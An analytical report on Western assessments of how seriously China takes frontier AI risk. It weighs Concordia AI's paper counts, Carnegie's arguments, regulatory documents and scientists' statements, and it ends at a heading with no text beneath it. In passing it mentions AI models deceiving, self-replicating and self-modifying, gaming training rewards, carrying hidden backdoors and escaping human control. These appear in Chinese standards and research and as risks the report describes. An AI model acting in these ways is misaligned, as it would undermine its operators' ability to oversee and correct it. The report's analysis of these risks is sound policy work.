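# Western China analysts' assessments of how seriously China takes frontier AI risk

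## The question, the analysts and the Chinese institutions they study

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier AI risk is the chance that such models cause very large harm. The harm could come from misuse, such as people using a model to make a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. It could also come from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it.

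Foreign analysts disagree about whether the Chinese government and Chinese companies take frontier AI risk seriously, even though they mostly read the same Party documents, technical papers and company releases. Some conclude that China's leading scientists, and increasingly its officials, worry about catastrophe. Others conclude that the government worries about political control and about falling behind the United States, and that it talks about safety when doing so is useful.

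American policy arguments depend heavily on the answer. The case for racing rests on the premise that Chinese developers would not slow down if American ones did. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September 2026 that the United States would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, as reported by Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Two years earlier, opponents of a California bill on safety testing had warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI", according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), from the journalism site Transformer. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

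Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in May 2026, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, that Beijing is unlikely to make or keep real safety commitments while it thinks it can catch up. He would therefore tighten export controls (US limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China), widen the American lead, and negotiate later from a stronger position. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke disagree in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an essay for The Wire China. They argue that China has taken real steps on safety and wants to cooperate, and that Washington is wasting the opportunity.

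Still, analysts' policy positions don't follow automatically from their reading of China. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks Chinese concern is real, wrote in May 2026 that it was a much better time for talks than 2024, but in the same article he rejected any deal that would trade chips for Chinese safety promises.

### The analysts and their stakes

Concordia AI is hard to classify as a Western analyst because it is a social enterprise based in Beijing, although it publishes a newsletter and the *State of AI Safety in China* reports in English for Western readers. It also takes part in the field it describes. Its founder, Brian Tse, has advised leading AI firms, according to the Bush China Foundation, and he called for international red lines on AI during a session at the 2024 Seoul summit. Kwan Yee Ng, who presents much of its policy research, has managed its work with the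 United Nations and on unofficial dialogues about AI, according to her Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile. Concordia also follows the safety research of a state-backed laboratory whose director, Zhou Bowen, was listed in its newsletter as a speaker at a safety forum it held in Shanghai in 2026.

This gives Concordia access that no one in Washington has. It also gives Concordia reasons to stay on good terms with the people it assesses, and to conclude that the field it exists to promote is growing. An organisation in Beijing is less free than a foreign one to criticise the Party.

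At the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Matt Sheehan and Singer direct a China AI programme built on Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data. Singer is fluent in Mandarin and also convenes Track 2 dialogues, according to his Carnegie profile. These are talks between experts of two countries who do not formally represent their governments. A retired US general who took part in one told DefenseScoop (2024) that the talks are meant to allow candour that official talks might not. They can give an analyst a skewed sample, because the Chinese experts who join talks on catastrophic risk are likely to be the ones who already care about it. Singer was also lead writer of the report that informed California's frontier AI law, so he has a position in the American debate too.

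Concordia and Carnegie are also not fully independent sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both Ng and Singer among its contributors, so agreement between the two organisations should count for less than agreement between two unconnected ones.

Some sceptics in Washington hold the hawkish view that China is racing for AI dominance, will not restrain itself for safety, and must be outpaced or pressured. McGuire comes close to this view. He worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department, which shows in how he interprets Chinese conduct. He then led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, so he knows the government's side of the argument first-hand and has a record to defend. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, treats advanced Chinese AI mainly as a growing threat to US national security.

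The Special Competitive Studies Project is harder to classify. Transformer places this policy institute among the groups behind Biden-era thinking on China and chips. Its director for global partnerships, Channing Lee, wrote the most useful sceptical account of 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* Lee accepts that Chinese safety work is real but doubts that the people doing it have much power.

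Scholars on the other side question the hawkish framing itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies frontier AI risk, wants more international cooperation on it, so the story of an unstoppable race is an obstacle to what he recommends. Kyle Chan of Brookings and Graham Webster of Stanford make related points about Chinese priorities in the Transformer article. The article also quotes Sheehan and Ng, and it grew out of a paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh. It discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, the foundation also funded two of the research centres that the article credits with shaping Biden's export controls, so the two camps don't divide neatly by funding.

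### The word anquan

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) writes "safety/security" wherever the context doesn't make clear which is meant.

Context sometimes makes the meaning of *anquan* clear. After a major Party meeting in July 2024, an article in the People's Daily, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for large general-purpose models to be safe and controllable. There, *anquan* means roughly what a Western AI safety researcher would mean by safety. By contrast, the standards that Chinese regulators released in March 2025 for chatbots and other generative AI list 31 *anquan* risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Alex Colville of the China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media, looked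 at sample test questions that one of the drafting bodies had helped to write. The questions treat Taiwan's democratisation as a matter of "undermining national unity". A chatbot that refuses to discuss the topic does well on *anquan*, but its refusal doesn't show whether it would help someone build a weapon.

Colville criticises Sheehan and Singer by name for seeing Chinese ideas of AI safety as converging with foreign ones. Sheehan was aware of the ambiguity of *anquan*, which he had spelled out a year earlier. They disagree about how often Chinese officials and companies have the foreign sense in mind. Settling that requires a close reading of each document, because a count of Chinese texts that mention AI *anquan* would not show which sense is meant.

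### Who decides, and how much a document binds

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces how the first Chinese AI rules came about. Lee's essay adds the planning and security bodies to that account.

| Body | What it is | Its part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | Xi Jinping, the Politburo and the Central Committee | Sets the priorities within which every ministry works |
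| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Party organ and main regulator of the internet, data and AI | Drafts most binding AI rules and oversees filings by developers |
| TC260 | Standards committee under the CAC | Writes technical standards and the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research ministry | Issues ethics principles and rules for reviewing research |
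| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; National Development and Reform Commission | Industrial and economic planners | Push factories, offices and services to adopt AI |
| Ministry of State Security | Civilian intelligence service | Guards against espionage and political threats |
| CAICT | Think tank under the industry ministry | Tests models and supplies experts to regulators |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Government-backed research laboratory | Does technical safety research and has its own frontier risk framework |

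In Sheehan's account of the early AI rules, Xi set the direction, scholars and think tanks supplied many of the ideas, and the CAC wrote the drafts, borrowing experts from other ministries and then collecting those ministries' signatures. Sheehan found little sign that Xi decided everything, as foreign readers often assume. The agencies compete with one another, so a paper expressing worry from one of them is not yet a government position.

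SCSP sorts the agencies by their priorities. The CAC and the state security ministry prioritise control over information and social order, while the industrial planners prioritise speed of adoption. Lee admits that the division is rough; the industry ministry, for example, co-signed rules on labelling AI content. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, also describe control and growth as the two aims between which Chinese AI policy has shifted since 2017. The sceptics and Carnegie agree on this but dispute the standing of a third concern, frontier risk, whose advocates sit mainly in universities, Shanghai AI Lab and parts of the science ministry. Some of these advocates now have an umbrella body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Lee judges that this community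 has far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Lee's best evidence is an essay of September 2026 by the state security minister, Chen Yixin, who set out six categories of AI risk and began with political security: fake videos, automated accounts and foreign "public-opinion warfare".

Chinese AI policy documents differ in force as well as authorship. In *AI Policy in China* (2024), a talk based on Concordia's research, Ng arranges them in layers, from Party directives through binding regulations to voluntary standards. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets national strategy, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Plenum decisions are among the most authoritative Chinese documents, but this one set no specific requirements for developers.

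At the next level down are regulations, three of which the CAC had led by the time of Ng's talk, covering recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. They require developers to register with the state and assess the safety/security of their own products. The regulators were worried about social stability and data security, but Ng pointed out that they could add a question about biological weapons to the self-assessment at any time.

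Standards rank below those. In a February 2024 document, TC260 told developers to watch their models for deception, self-replication and self-modification, and for misuse in cyberattacks or in biological and chemical weapons. The document contained no concrete tests for these. In 2024, then, frontier risk appeared in vague terms at the top level and in precise terms in the standards, but not at the middle level, which has legal force. The levels are not perfectly separate, though, because developers' compulsory self-assessments largely followed the TC260 document, which gave a nominally voluntary text some practical force.

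### Five tests of seriousness

"Taking risk seriously" can mean at least five things, and a government can do one without the next. *Awareness* is whether officials and developers know about the risk and accept that it exists. *Priority* is where they rank it among their other aims. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that illustrates the difference. Its writers acknowledged that very advanced AI could escape human control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority for governance because they thought it unlikely in the near term. This position is coherent, and both optimists and sceptics about China's seriousness could fairly cite it.

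*Effort* is whether people spend time and money on reducing the risk. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety by Chinese researchers in the six months before May 2024. Researchers can do this work without leaders giving it much priority. Sheehan noted in 2024 that most of it came from university groups and relatively little from the leading AI companies.

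*Obligation* is whether anyone has to act. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a binding rule from Chinese regulators about companion chatbots for children, which shows that the state can compel AI companies. It also describes a TC260 report on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The report includes limits on autonomy and ways for humans to intervene, but nobody is required to follow it.

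*Acceptance of cost*, the hardest test, is whether a government or company gives up something it wants, such as speed or revenue, for safety. At his Washington summit with President Trump in September 2026, Xi said that AI must stay under human control, and the two leaders agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. SCSP notes that neither side agreed to slow anything down. Both countries failed the test on that occasion, so the result is weak evidence about China in particular.

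Analysts disagree in large part because they are answering different questions on this list. Concordia can be right that Chinese safety research is growing even if McGuire is also right that Beijing would refuse a commitment that required significant sacrifices.

### Diagnostic evidence

Where analysts do answer the same question, the useful evidence is diagnostic, meaning it is clearly more likely if one reading of China is true than if the rival reading is. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Chinese leaders are worried about frontier risk or merely posturing. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on frontier AI risk from a summit in Britain. If worried leaders had a 95% chance of signing and posturing leaders 90%, the signature should raise the observer's probability that the leaders are worried from 50% to only about 51%. A rule that kept a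 profitable Chinese model off the market until it passed a test of whether it could help with biological weapons would be much stronger evidence. If worried leaders had a 30% chance of imposing such a rule and posturing leaders 3%, its introduction should raise the same observer's probability from 50% to about 91%.

The numbers are invented, but the point about Bletchley is Sheehan's. The declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and Chinese officials had long feared being shut out of international rule-making, so they had reason to sign whether or not they took frontier AI risk seriously.

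Hostile statements can be equally uninformative about how seriously China takes AI risk. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slowing frontier development and for tighter export controls on China. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering", and some observers concluded that Beijing had rejected safety cooperation altogether. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) reply that the Party will always answer an attack on itself before a technology proposal. A worried leadership would therefore have reacted much like an indifferent one. They give more weight to the wider Chinese discussion, where they found more scepticism about a slowdown than outright rejection. However, some of this evidence comes from private conversations with influential Chinese policy people,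 which outsiders cannot check.

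## What Concordia AI's reports measure and what they show

Many of the English-language statistics on Chinese AI safety research come from Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* reports, published in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. By the time the second edition came out, Concordia AI had briefed more than a dozen organisations on the first, including Brookings, Google DeepMind and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The reports therefore have some influence on what Western analysts believe, so it matters how Concordia AI arrives at its numbers.

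### How Concordia builds the reports

The reports initially covered six areas: domestic governance, international governance, technical research, expert views, company practice and public opinion. The evidence is much better in some areas than in others. For governance, Concordia AI collects laws, standards and official speeches, and for technical research it counts papers. For public opinion, it relies on polls by others, which have been poor. It found only one new poll for the spring 2024 edition. In that poll, 63% of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control, but more than two-thirds of the sample were under 35, and it was unclear what respondents understood "loss of control" to mean.

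Concordia AI's account of company practice depends on what companies choose to publish. In its review of 2024, it found so little about their internal safety work that it covered their public commitments and their executives' stated views instead. This matters when comparing company practice across years, because making a pledge takes much less effort than running a safety test.

Concordia AI uses the definition of frontier AI from the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, which includes general-purpose models and narrower systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", but the reports leave out most security topics, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft. They also leave out autonomous weapons. They still cover misuse for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, as well as robustness, meaning a model's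 resistance to attempts to trick it past its safeguards.

Concordia AI's database includes papers and preprints on the safety of frontier models if Chinese authors contributed substantially to them. It excludes safety papers on smaller models, and Concordia AI acknowledges that this leaves out many relevant papers. Concordia AI sorts the papers by research direction. Alignment covers work on controlling what AI systems tend to do and making it beneficial. Systemic safety covers wider dangers, including scientific misuse and deepfakes. Robustness is a separate category. Concordia AI divides monitoring into tests for hazardous abilities, interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model) and other monitoring research, including work on hidden backdoors.

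A "frontier safety paper" is any paper about the safety of frontier models, whether or not it concerns catastrophe. A paper on watermarking a chatbot's text would count. The notable papers in the 2024 edition include a test from Shanghai AI Lab that checks models for Chinese values such as harmony as well as for ordinary harmlessness. Concordia's filter therefore removes much, but not all, of the ambiguity in *anquan*.

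Concordia also counts "key" Chinese research groups. It looks at the last two or three people named on each paper, assuming they guided the work, and counts a group if one of them has at least three papers. It uses "Chinese" broadly. The 2024 list included Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a ByteDance team whose relevant researchers were based in the United States.

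### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The first edition ran to about 160 pages. Its executive summary, reproduced in the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, describes a government that had strong tools but was not yet using them on frontier risk. At least 13 notable labs had published safety preprints in the previous year, and frontier risk had become a common topic among Chinese experts. But companies had taken a largely "passive" approach, and the tests they described publicly dealt mainly with truthfulness and toxic content, not dangerous capabilities.

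By spring 2024, Chinese research on frontier AI safety had grown, but the government's approach had hardly changed. Concordia AI counted nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month over the previous six months, up from six a month over the seven months before that. Its count of key research groups fell from 13 to 11, but only because it had tightened its criteria. It dropped five groups with too few recent papers, merged two at Tsinghua University and added four. Concordia also found that China had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in the previous six months, and that national leaders were promoting both faster development and stronger safety/security "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues".

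The Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight came two months later. Concordia AI's review of the year listed the call as one of the most notable developments of 2024. The review also updated Concordia's counts to about seven papers a month in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024. Output had been steady through 2024, and Concordia suggested that interest might have levelled off after the surge that followed ChatGPT.

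Any such pause was short, because in the summer of 2025 Tse wrote that the number of frontier safety papers had more than doubled in a year. In Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview about the 2025 edition, he said there were around 31 groups and named Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong as the leading cities.

The latest figures are from July 2026. Concordia counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). It identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored roughly one paper in ten. Concordia also found that official concern had shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do, as companies began to deploy agents, and that only five of the ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety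 test results alongside any release in the past year, according to Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026).

| Concordia publication | Frontier safety papers | Key groups | A gap Concordia reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 edition | – | At least 13 labs, by a looser standard | Company tests did not cover dangerous capabilities |
| Spring 2024 edition | Nearly 15 a month over six months | 11 | No new binding rules on frontier AI |
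| Review of 2024 | About 18 a month over the year | 24 | Little known about companies' internal practice |
| 2025 edition | More than doubled in a year, according to Tse | Around 31 | Few usable opinion surveys |
| July 2026 edition | 57 in April 2026; around 36 in June 2025 | 28 | Five of ten leading developers reported no safety results with a release |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2024 numbers are averages and the 2026 ones are single months, which can be high if a conference deadline falls in them. The rise from 36 to 57 is about 58%, but comparing two different months might have given 30% or 90%. Still, the increase from 15 to 57 is too large to be explained by one unusually high month.

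The group counts are less reliable. They more than doubled between May and December 2024, from 11 to 24, while the monthly number of papers held steady. Concordia AI suggested that more researchers were making frontier safety a main focus of their work. That may be right, but its database had also grown from about 13 months of papers to about 20, and a longer period makes it easier for a group to reach the three-paper threshold. The later drop from around 31 groups to 28 is equally hard to interpret, because it could reflect either a stricter rule for counting groups or fewer groups writing more papers.

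### What a count of papers can show

Chinese researchers wrote roughly 130 frontier safety papers in 13 months. They averaged six a month for the first seven months and nearly 15 a month for the last six, so about two-thirds of the total came from those last six months.

The number of papers shows that some people in China work on frontier safety, but without further information it is a poor guide to how much effort they put in. If each paper took four people three months of full-time work, 90 papers would have occupied about 180 people for the whole half-year. If each took two people six weeks, the figure would be about 40. Both assumptions are invented but plausible.

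The counts of safety papers come without a total for the wider field, so they don't show whether safety's share of research has grown. Suppose Chinese researchers published 1,200 papers on large models in June 2025 and 1,900 in April 2026. Safety would then have made up 3% of the total in both months, and the 58% rise in safety papers would show only that the whole field had grown. If the total had stayed at 1,200, safety's share would have risen to nearly 5%, which would suggest that researchers' priorities were changing. The spring 2024 edition breaks down safety papers by topic but gives no total for Chinese AI research. The missing total matters to the dispute over how seriously China takes frontier AI risk, because a boom in research on large models would produce more safety papers even if nobody had become more worried.

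The spring 2024 edition also doesn't provide an American count made by the same rules, so readers can't tell whether China is catching up with the United States or falling behind. Such a comparison would need a rule for papers with authors in both countries, since they could count for both. Three of the 2024 papers on AI in science that Concordia AI singled out were international collaborations.

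Concordia AI tried to measure the quality of the research. In spring 2024, eight of the 11 research groups it identified as key had a senior researcher who had received a best-paper award or nomination at a leading conference or appeared on a Stanford list of the most cited scientists. It concluded that the groups' safety research was likely to be of high quality, though it called the measures incomplete and lagging. This is weak evidence, because the awards and citations are mostly for earlier work on other subjects, and a distinguished researcher can be listed as an author of a routine safety paper.

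Funding would be a better measure of priority than the number of papers, and the little public information available suggests that the sums are small. The 2024 edition lists grant calls from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. One offered 3 million yuan, with two of its six research directions on safety, and another offered 20 million yuan, with one of 11 on safety. If the foundation divided each sum evenly between directions, safety would have received about 2.8 million yuan, or roughly $390,000. A third call offered 2.6 million yuan per project, and one of its 19 directions touched on value alignment. University groups and Shanghai AI Lab have other income, so the total must be larger, but nobody can work it out from the number of papers. Researchers outside the big institutions seem to have very little funding. EconoTimes quotes Nick Corvino, who wrote about them for the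 newsletter ChinaTalk, as saying that they have "basically no money", and notes that the available data don't show how much reaches them.

Statements and events are harder to count well than papers. In Concordia AI's review of 2024, the section on expert views covers only experts who had voiced concern about frontier risk, although Concordia AI acknowledged that others disagreed. The section can show that prominent people are worried, but not what share of Chinese experts they make up, and a reader who skips the caveat will probably overestimate that share.

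The same review's conference data are more useful because they include totals. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, forums on safety and governance rose from ten of 133 in 2023 to 15 of 107 in 2024, or from about 8% to 14%. The Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing had none in either year. Central government ministries support both events, so the increase in Shanghai is a modest sign of at least official tolerance. Concordia itself hosted one of the 2024 safety forums in Shanghai.

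Concordia AI found that two of the eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues between China and the West since 2022 that focused on AI were mainly about frontier safety. For comparison, it counted more than 40 dialogues of all kinds between China and the United States alone.

### Tse's essay and Concordia's caveats

Tse has drawn a firmer conclusion than the data in the reports support. In his TIME essay *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025), he attacked the American argument that regulating AI is pointless because China doesn't care about safety. He wrote that for Chinese leaders "safety isn't a constraint; it's a prerequisite", and that AI safety had become a political priority.

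He cites several kinds of evidence. Xi had chaired a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 and warned of "unprecedented" risks. The national emergency plan listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators required assessments before release and had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. China had issued more national AI standards in half a year than in the previous three years combined. He also cites the doubling of safety papers. In Longterm Wiki's *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously*, a partial copy of the TIME page, the claims about political priority and standards link to Concordia's own 2025 report, so the essay and the report should count as one piece of evidence.

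The Politburo session is the best of this evidence, since the time of China's top leaders is scarce. It is evidence about awareness and, to some degree, priority. The assessments and removals are evidence about obligation, and they show that the state can keep a product off the market. But a few months before the essay, Concordia AI itself wrote that the assessments test for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. A company can break those rules in many ways that don't involve weapons or loss of control, so the 3,500 removals may be unrelated to frontier risk. The number of standards is weak evidence for the same reason, since Concordia AI found in 2024 that the new ones dealt mainly with content.

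Tse also quoted Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver can't accelerate with confidence if the brakes aren't under control. According to Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19*, Ding was rejecting the idea that development and safety conflict, and he added that China would not engage in reckless international competition. The remark is good evidence that a senior official thinks safety is useful, but no evidence that he would accept slower development, because in his analogy brakes make speed possible.

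Concordia AI's newsletters are more guarded than the essay. Its *World AI Conference Recap* on the 2025 conference reported that a new Chinese action plan contained detailed safety proposals, but that its implementation remained unclear and plans for a global AI cooperation body were still vague. *AI Safety in China #23* observed that AI talks in APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, had so far focused more on development than on safety or governance. China's arms control white paper raised the danger of AI combined with dual-use chemicals, but Concordia AI pointed out that it omitted other AI-driven weapons risks and cyber misuse. Concordia AI also judged that TC260's 2026 report on agents dealt mostly with near-term operational problems such as data leaks.

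The essay and the newsletters differ partly because they have different purposes. Tse was answering people who say that China doesn't care at all, and his evidence easily refutes them. But the essay's title makes a broader claim, since "taking AI safety seriously" could mean passing any of the five tests. The essay has good evidence of awareness and fair evidence of effort, and its evidence on obligation is mostly about other kinds of risk. Its opening paragraphs give no example of China giving up something valuable to reduce frontier risk.

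### Concordia's interest in the answer

Concordia AI has a stake in the field it assesses, and its reporting on Chinese standards, companies and forums often covers work it helped to produce. In the 2024 edition it disclosed that it had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, though it said that none of this money was connected with the report and that no government funded it. It was also deputy chief expert on the safety governance committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, and in the same edition it named that committee as the part of the alliance most active on frontier safety. Tse told Cognitive Revolution that Concordia also sits on national standards committees, advises government bodies and helps AI companies write safety frameworks, including one with Shanghai AI Lab.

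Concordia hopes for an internationally coordinated slowdown in AI development, which gives it a reason to present China's attitude to AI risk favourably abroad. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, an article for the news site SFist, that a Concordia delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026. Tse and Ng said their discussions covered the possibility of such a slowdown. According to Ng, the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

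However, the reports contain many embarrassing findings, which suggests that this interest has not corrupted them. In 2024 Concordia AI tightened its criteria for key groups, and its headline number fell. It reported that research on interpretability was lacking. It also found that DeepSeek had published no concrete safety measures for its V2 model and no results from any safety benchmark. Shanghai AI Lab, which later became Concordia AI's co-author, had claimed a new method to stop a model gaming its training rewards, but Concordia AI noted that the lab never explained in its technical report how it measured success. In May 2026 Concordia AI announced, based on its own Frontier AI Risk Monitor, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

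Concordia AI also reported weak attention to AI safety from China's leadership. Premier Li Qiang and the head of the national planning agency each visited AI labs around the annual parliamentary meetings of 2024. Concordia AI found only one brief reference to AI safety in the public materials from these visits, on a slide that a research institute showed Li.

Any bias in the reports seems to lie in how Concordia AI interprets unclear evidence, where a sceptic could accept the same facts and draw the opposite conclusion. The fintech company Ant Group said in 2023 that nearly 20% of its technical staff for large models worked on ethics. Concordia AI said it couldn't verify this but suggested the claim might show that Chinese companies have incentives to improve their safety practices, though it might equally show that they have incentives to make such claims. In January 2024 the Ministry of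 State Security listed AI among areas of "non-traditional security". Concordia AI took the term as a hint of greater interest in international cooperation, although it also reported that the ministry wrote mainly about data theft, cyberattacks and political threats.

The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results available at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. The 3.6% figure is compatible with Concordia's figure of five developers in ten because Concordia counts a developer that reports results with just one release in a year. SemiAnalysis counted every release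 and went back to 2021, when few companies anywhere published such tests.

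## Carnegie's argument that expert concern has reached Chinese policy

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has examined whether Chinese researchers' concerns about AI safety have influenced officials. In August 2024 he wrote that there was "mounting evidence" that China shared foreign worries about catastrophic AI risk. He argued that some of the country's most eminent computer scientists had become worried, that such people have more say over policy in China than in the United States, and that their language had then begun to appear in Party documents.

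The obvious objection to Sheehan's argument is that the Chinese government ignores most of what scholars propose about AI. The Chinese tech policy newsletter Geopolitechs made this point in September 2025 in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. It said that academics were still debating AI governance intensely, but that the government had grown much more cautious and many of the debates seemed to have limited influence on policymaking. The objection applies differently to each part of Sheehan's argument.

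### What the scientists said

Sheehan's early example is Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory and a dean at Peking University. In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The paper warned that an AGI might improve itself repeatedly until it far surpassed humans, and that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan concedes that none of this was new. He thinks the paper matters because Gao sat on several high-level advisory bodies and, as of 2024, was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI.

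The paper itself is not very good. Its list of dangers roughly matches Western ones, according to Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". But its solutions are muddled. Gao and his co-authors propose evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give an AGI human values, then a paragraph later call this extremely difficult and conclude that only a complete emulation of a human brain would work. So the paper is evidence that senior people were willing to put their names to the worry, but not that they had a serious research plan. Gao also doesn't seem to have thought the danger was close, since he described AGI as a distant possibility at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024.

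Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University has been much more insistent. Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and graduates of his elite undergraduate programme have founded several leading AI companies. In October 2023 he wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, in which they raised the possibility of human extinction and asked big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Yao also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior Chinese and Western scientists sign joint statements. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the signatories, including the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, recommended red lines for AI developers. At the Shanghai conference that July, Yao said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

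Logogram considers whether such statements are meant for foreigners by looking at three other scientists: Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab; and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua. Most of their remarks were in Chinese, many of them at events with only Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English. This is fairly good evidence that the three men were addressing other Chinese people rather than trying to fool foreigners. This evidence is less useful for Yao, who made many of his best-known statements jointly with foreign colleagues.

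We can't tell from these scientists' sincerity how much they would do about the risk. Huang signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he has said that people should invest as much in dealing with risks as in development. Yet his academy has not produced much safety research, though Zhou's laboratory has. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a commercial reason to stress the dangers.

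### Whether officials listen to them

American debates about AI policy often focus on technology executives. Sheehan argues that Chinese executives have less appetite for public argument and less ability to shape it, and that academics fill the government's advisory bodies instead. One example is Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the science ministry advisory committee that wrote a set of ethical norms for AI in 2021, and he signed the 2023 paper on extreme risks with Yao.

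Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) note in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials, who keep research priorities in line with national goals. A professor with access to the leadership therefore has reason not to use it for proposals the leadership would dislike.

In *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, an interview for the China Media Project, Colville (2024) asked Sheehan what Party leaders understand about AI. "We don't really know," Sheehan replied. He noted that Xi had sent Yao a personal letter of congratulation, but said one had to infer from circumstantial evidence whether Yao's warnings were getting through. The letter is very weak evidence because, whatever Xi thought about AI risk, he would have had reason to congratulate a Turing Award winner who had returned to China.

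The Politburo's study sessions are better evidence. The computer scientist Zheng Nanning briefed its second session on AI in April 2025. Three months later, he warned about loss of control at the Shanghai conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event. Both scientists who had led the Politburo's AI sessions by then had therefore raised the danger in public. But each did so only after his session, and Gao's took place in 2018, three years before his paper. It is unknown whether either man mentioned the danger to the Politburo.

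There is one well-documented case of scholars changing a Chinese AI rule. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI that would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and outputs, a standard no developer could meet. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments. The final version, released in July, reflected many of their suggestions, as Singer and Sheehan recount in their July 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper.

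This case shows that the CAC will listen to experts, but the experts were asking it to loosen a rule. The search company Baidu was quietly lobbying for similar changes, and Sheehan told Colville that other parts of the bureaucracy had objected to sacrificing the AI industry for censorship. Because companies, economic officials and scholars were all pushing for the same thing, it is hard to know how much the scholars contributed. A much better test would be a case in which experts worried about frontier risk won a rule that cost developers money, over the industrial planners' objections, but Sheehan and Singer don't offer one.

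Experts have also had less success at getting new legislation. An unofficial draft of a national AI law was circulating by August 2023, and the idea had momentum for a while. By September 2024, Sheehan thought the government had "pumped the brakes" and that a law was probably at least two years away. In October 2026, Concordia AI was still covering expert drafts. The lack of a law after three years of scholarly drafting is about what Geopolitechs would have predicted.

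### How Sheehan reads the official texts

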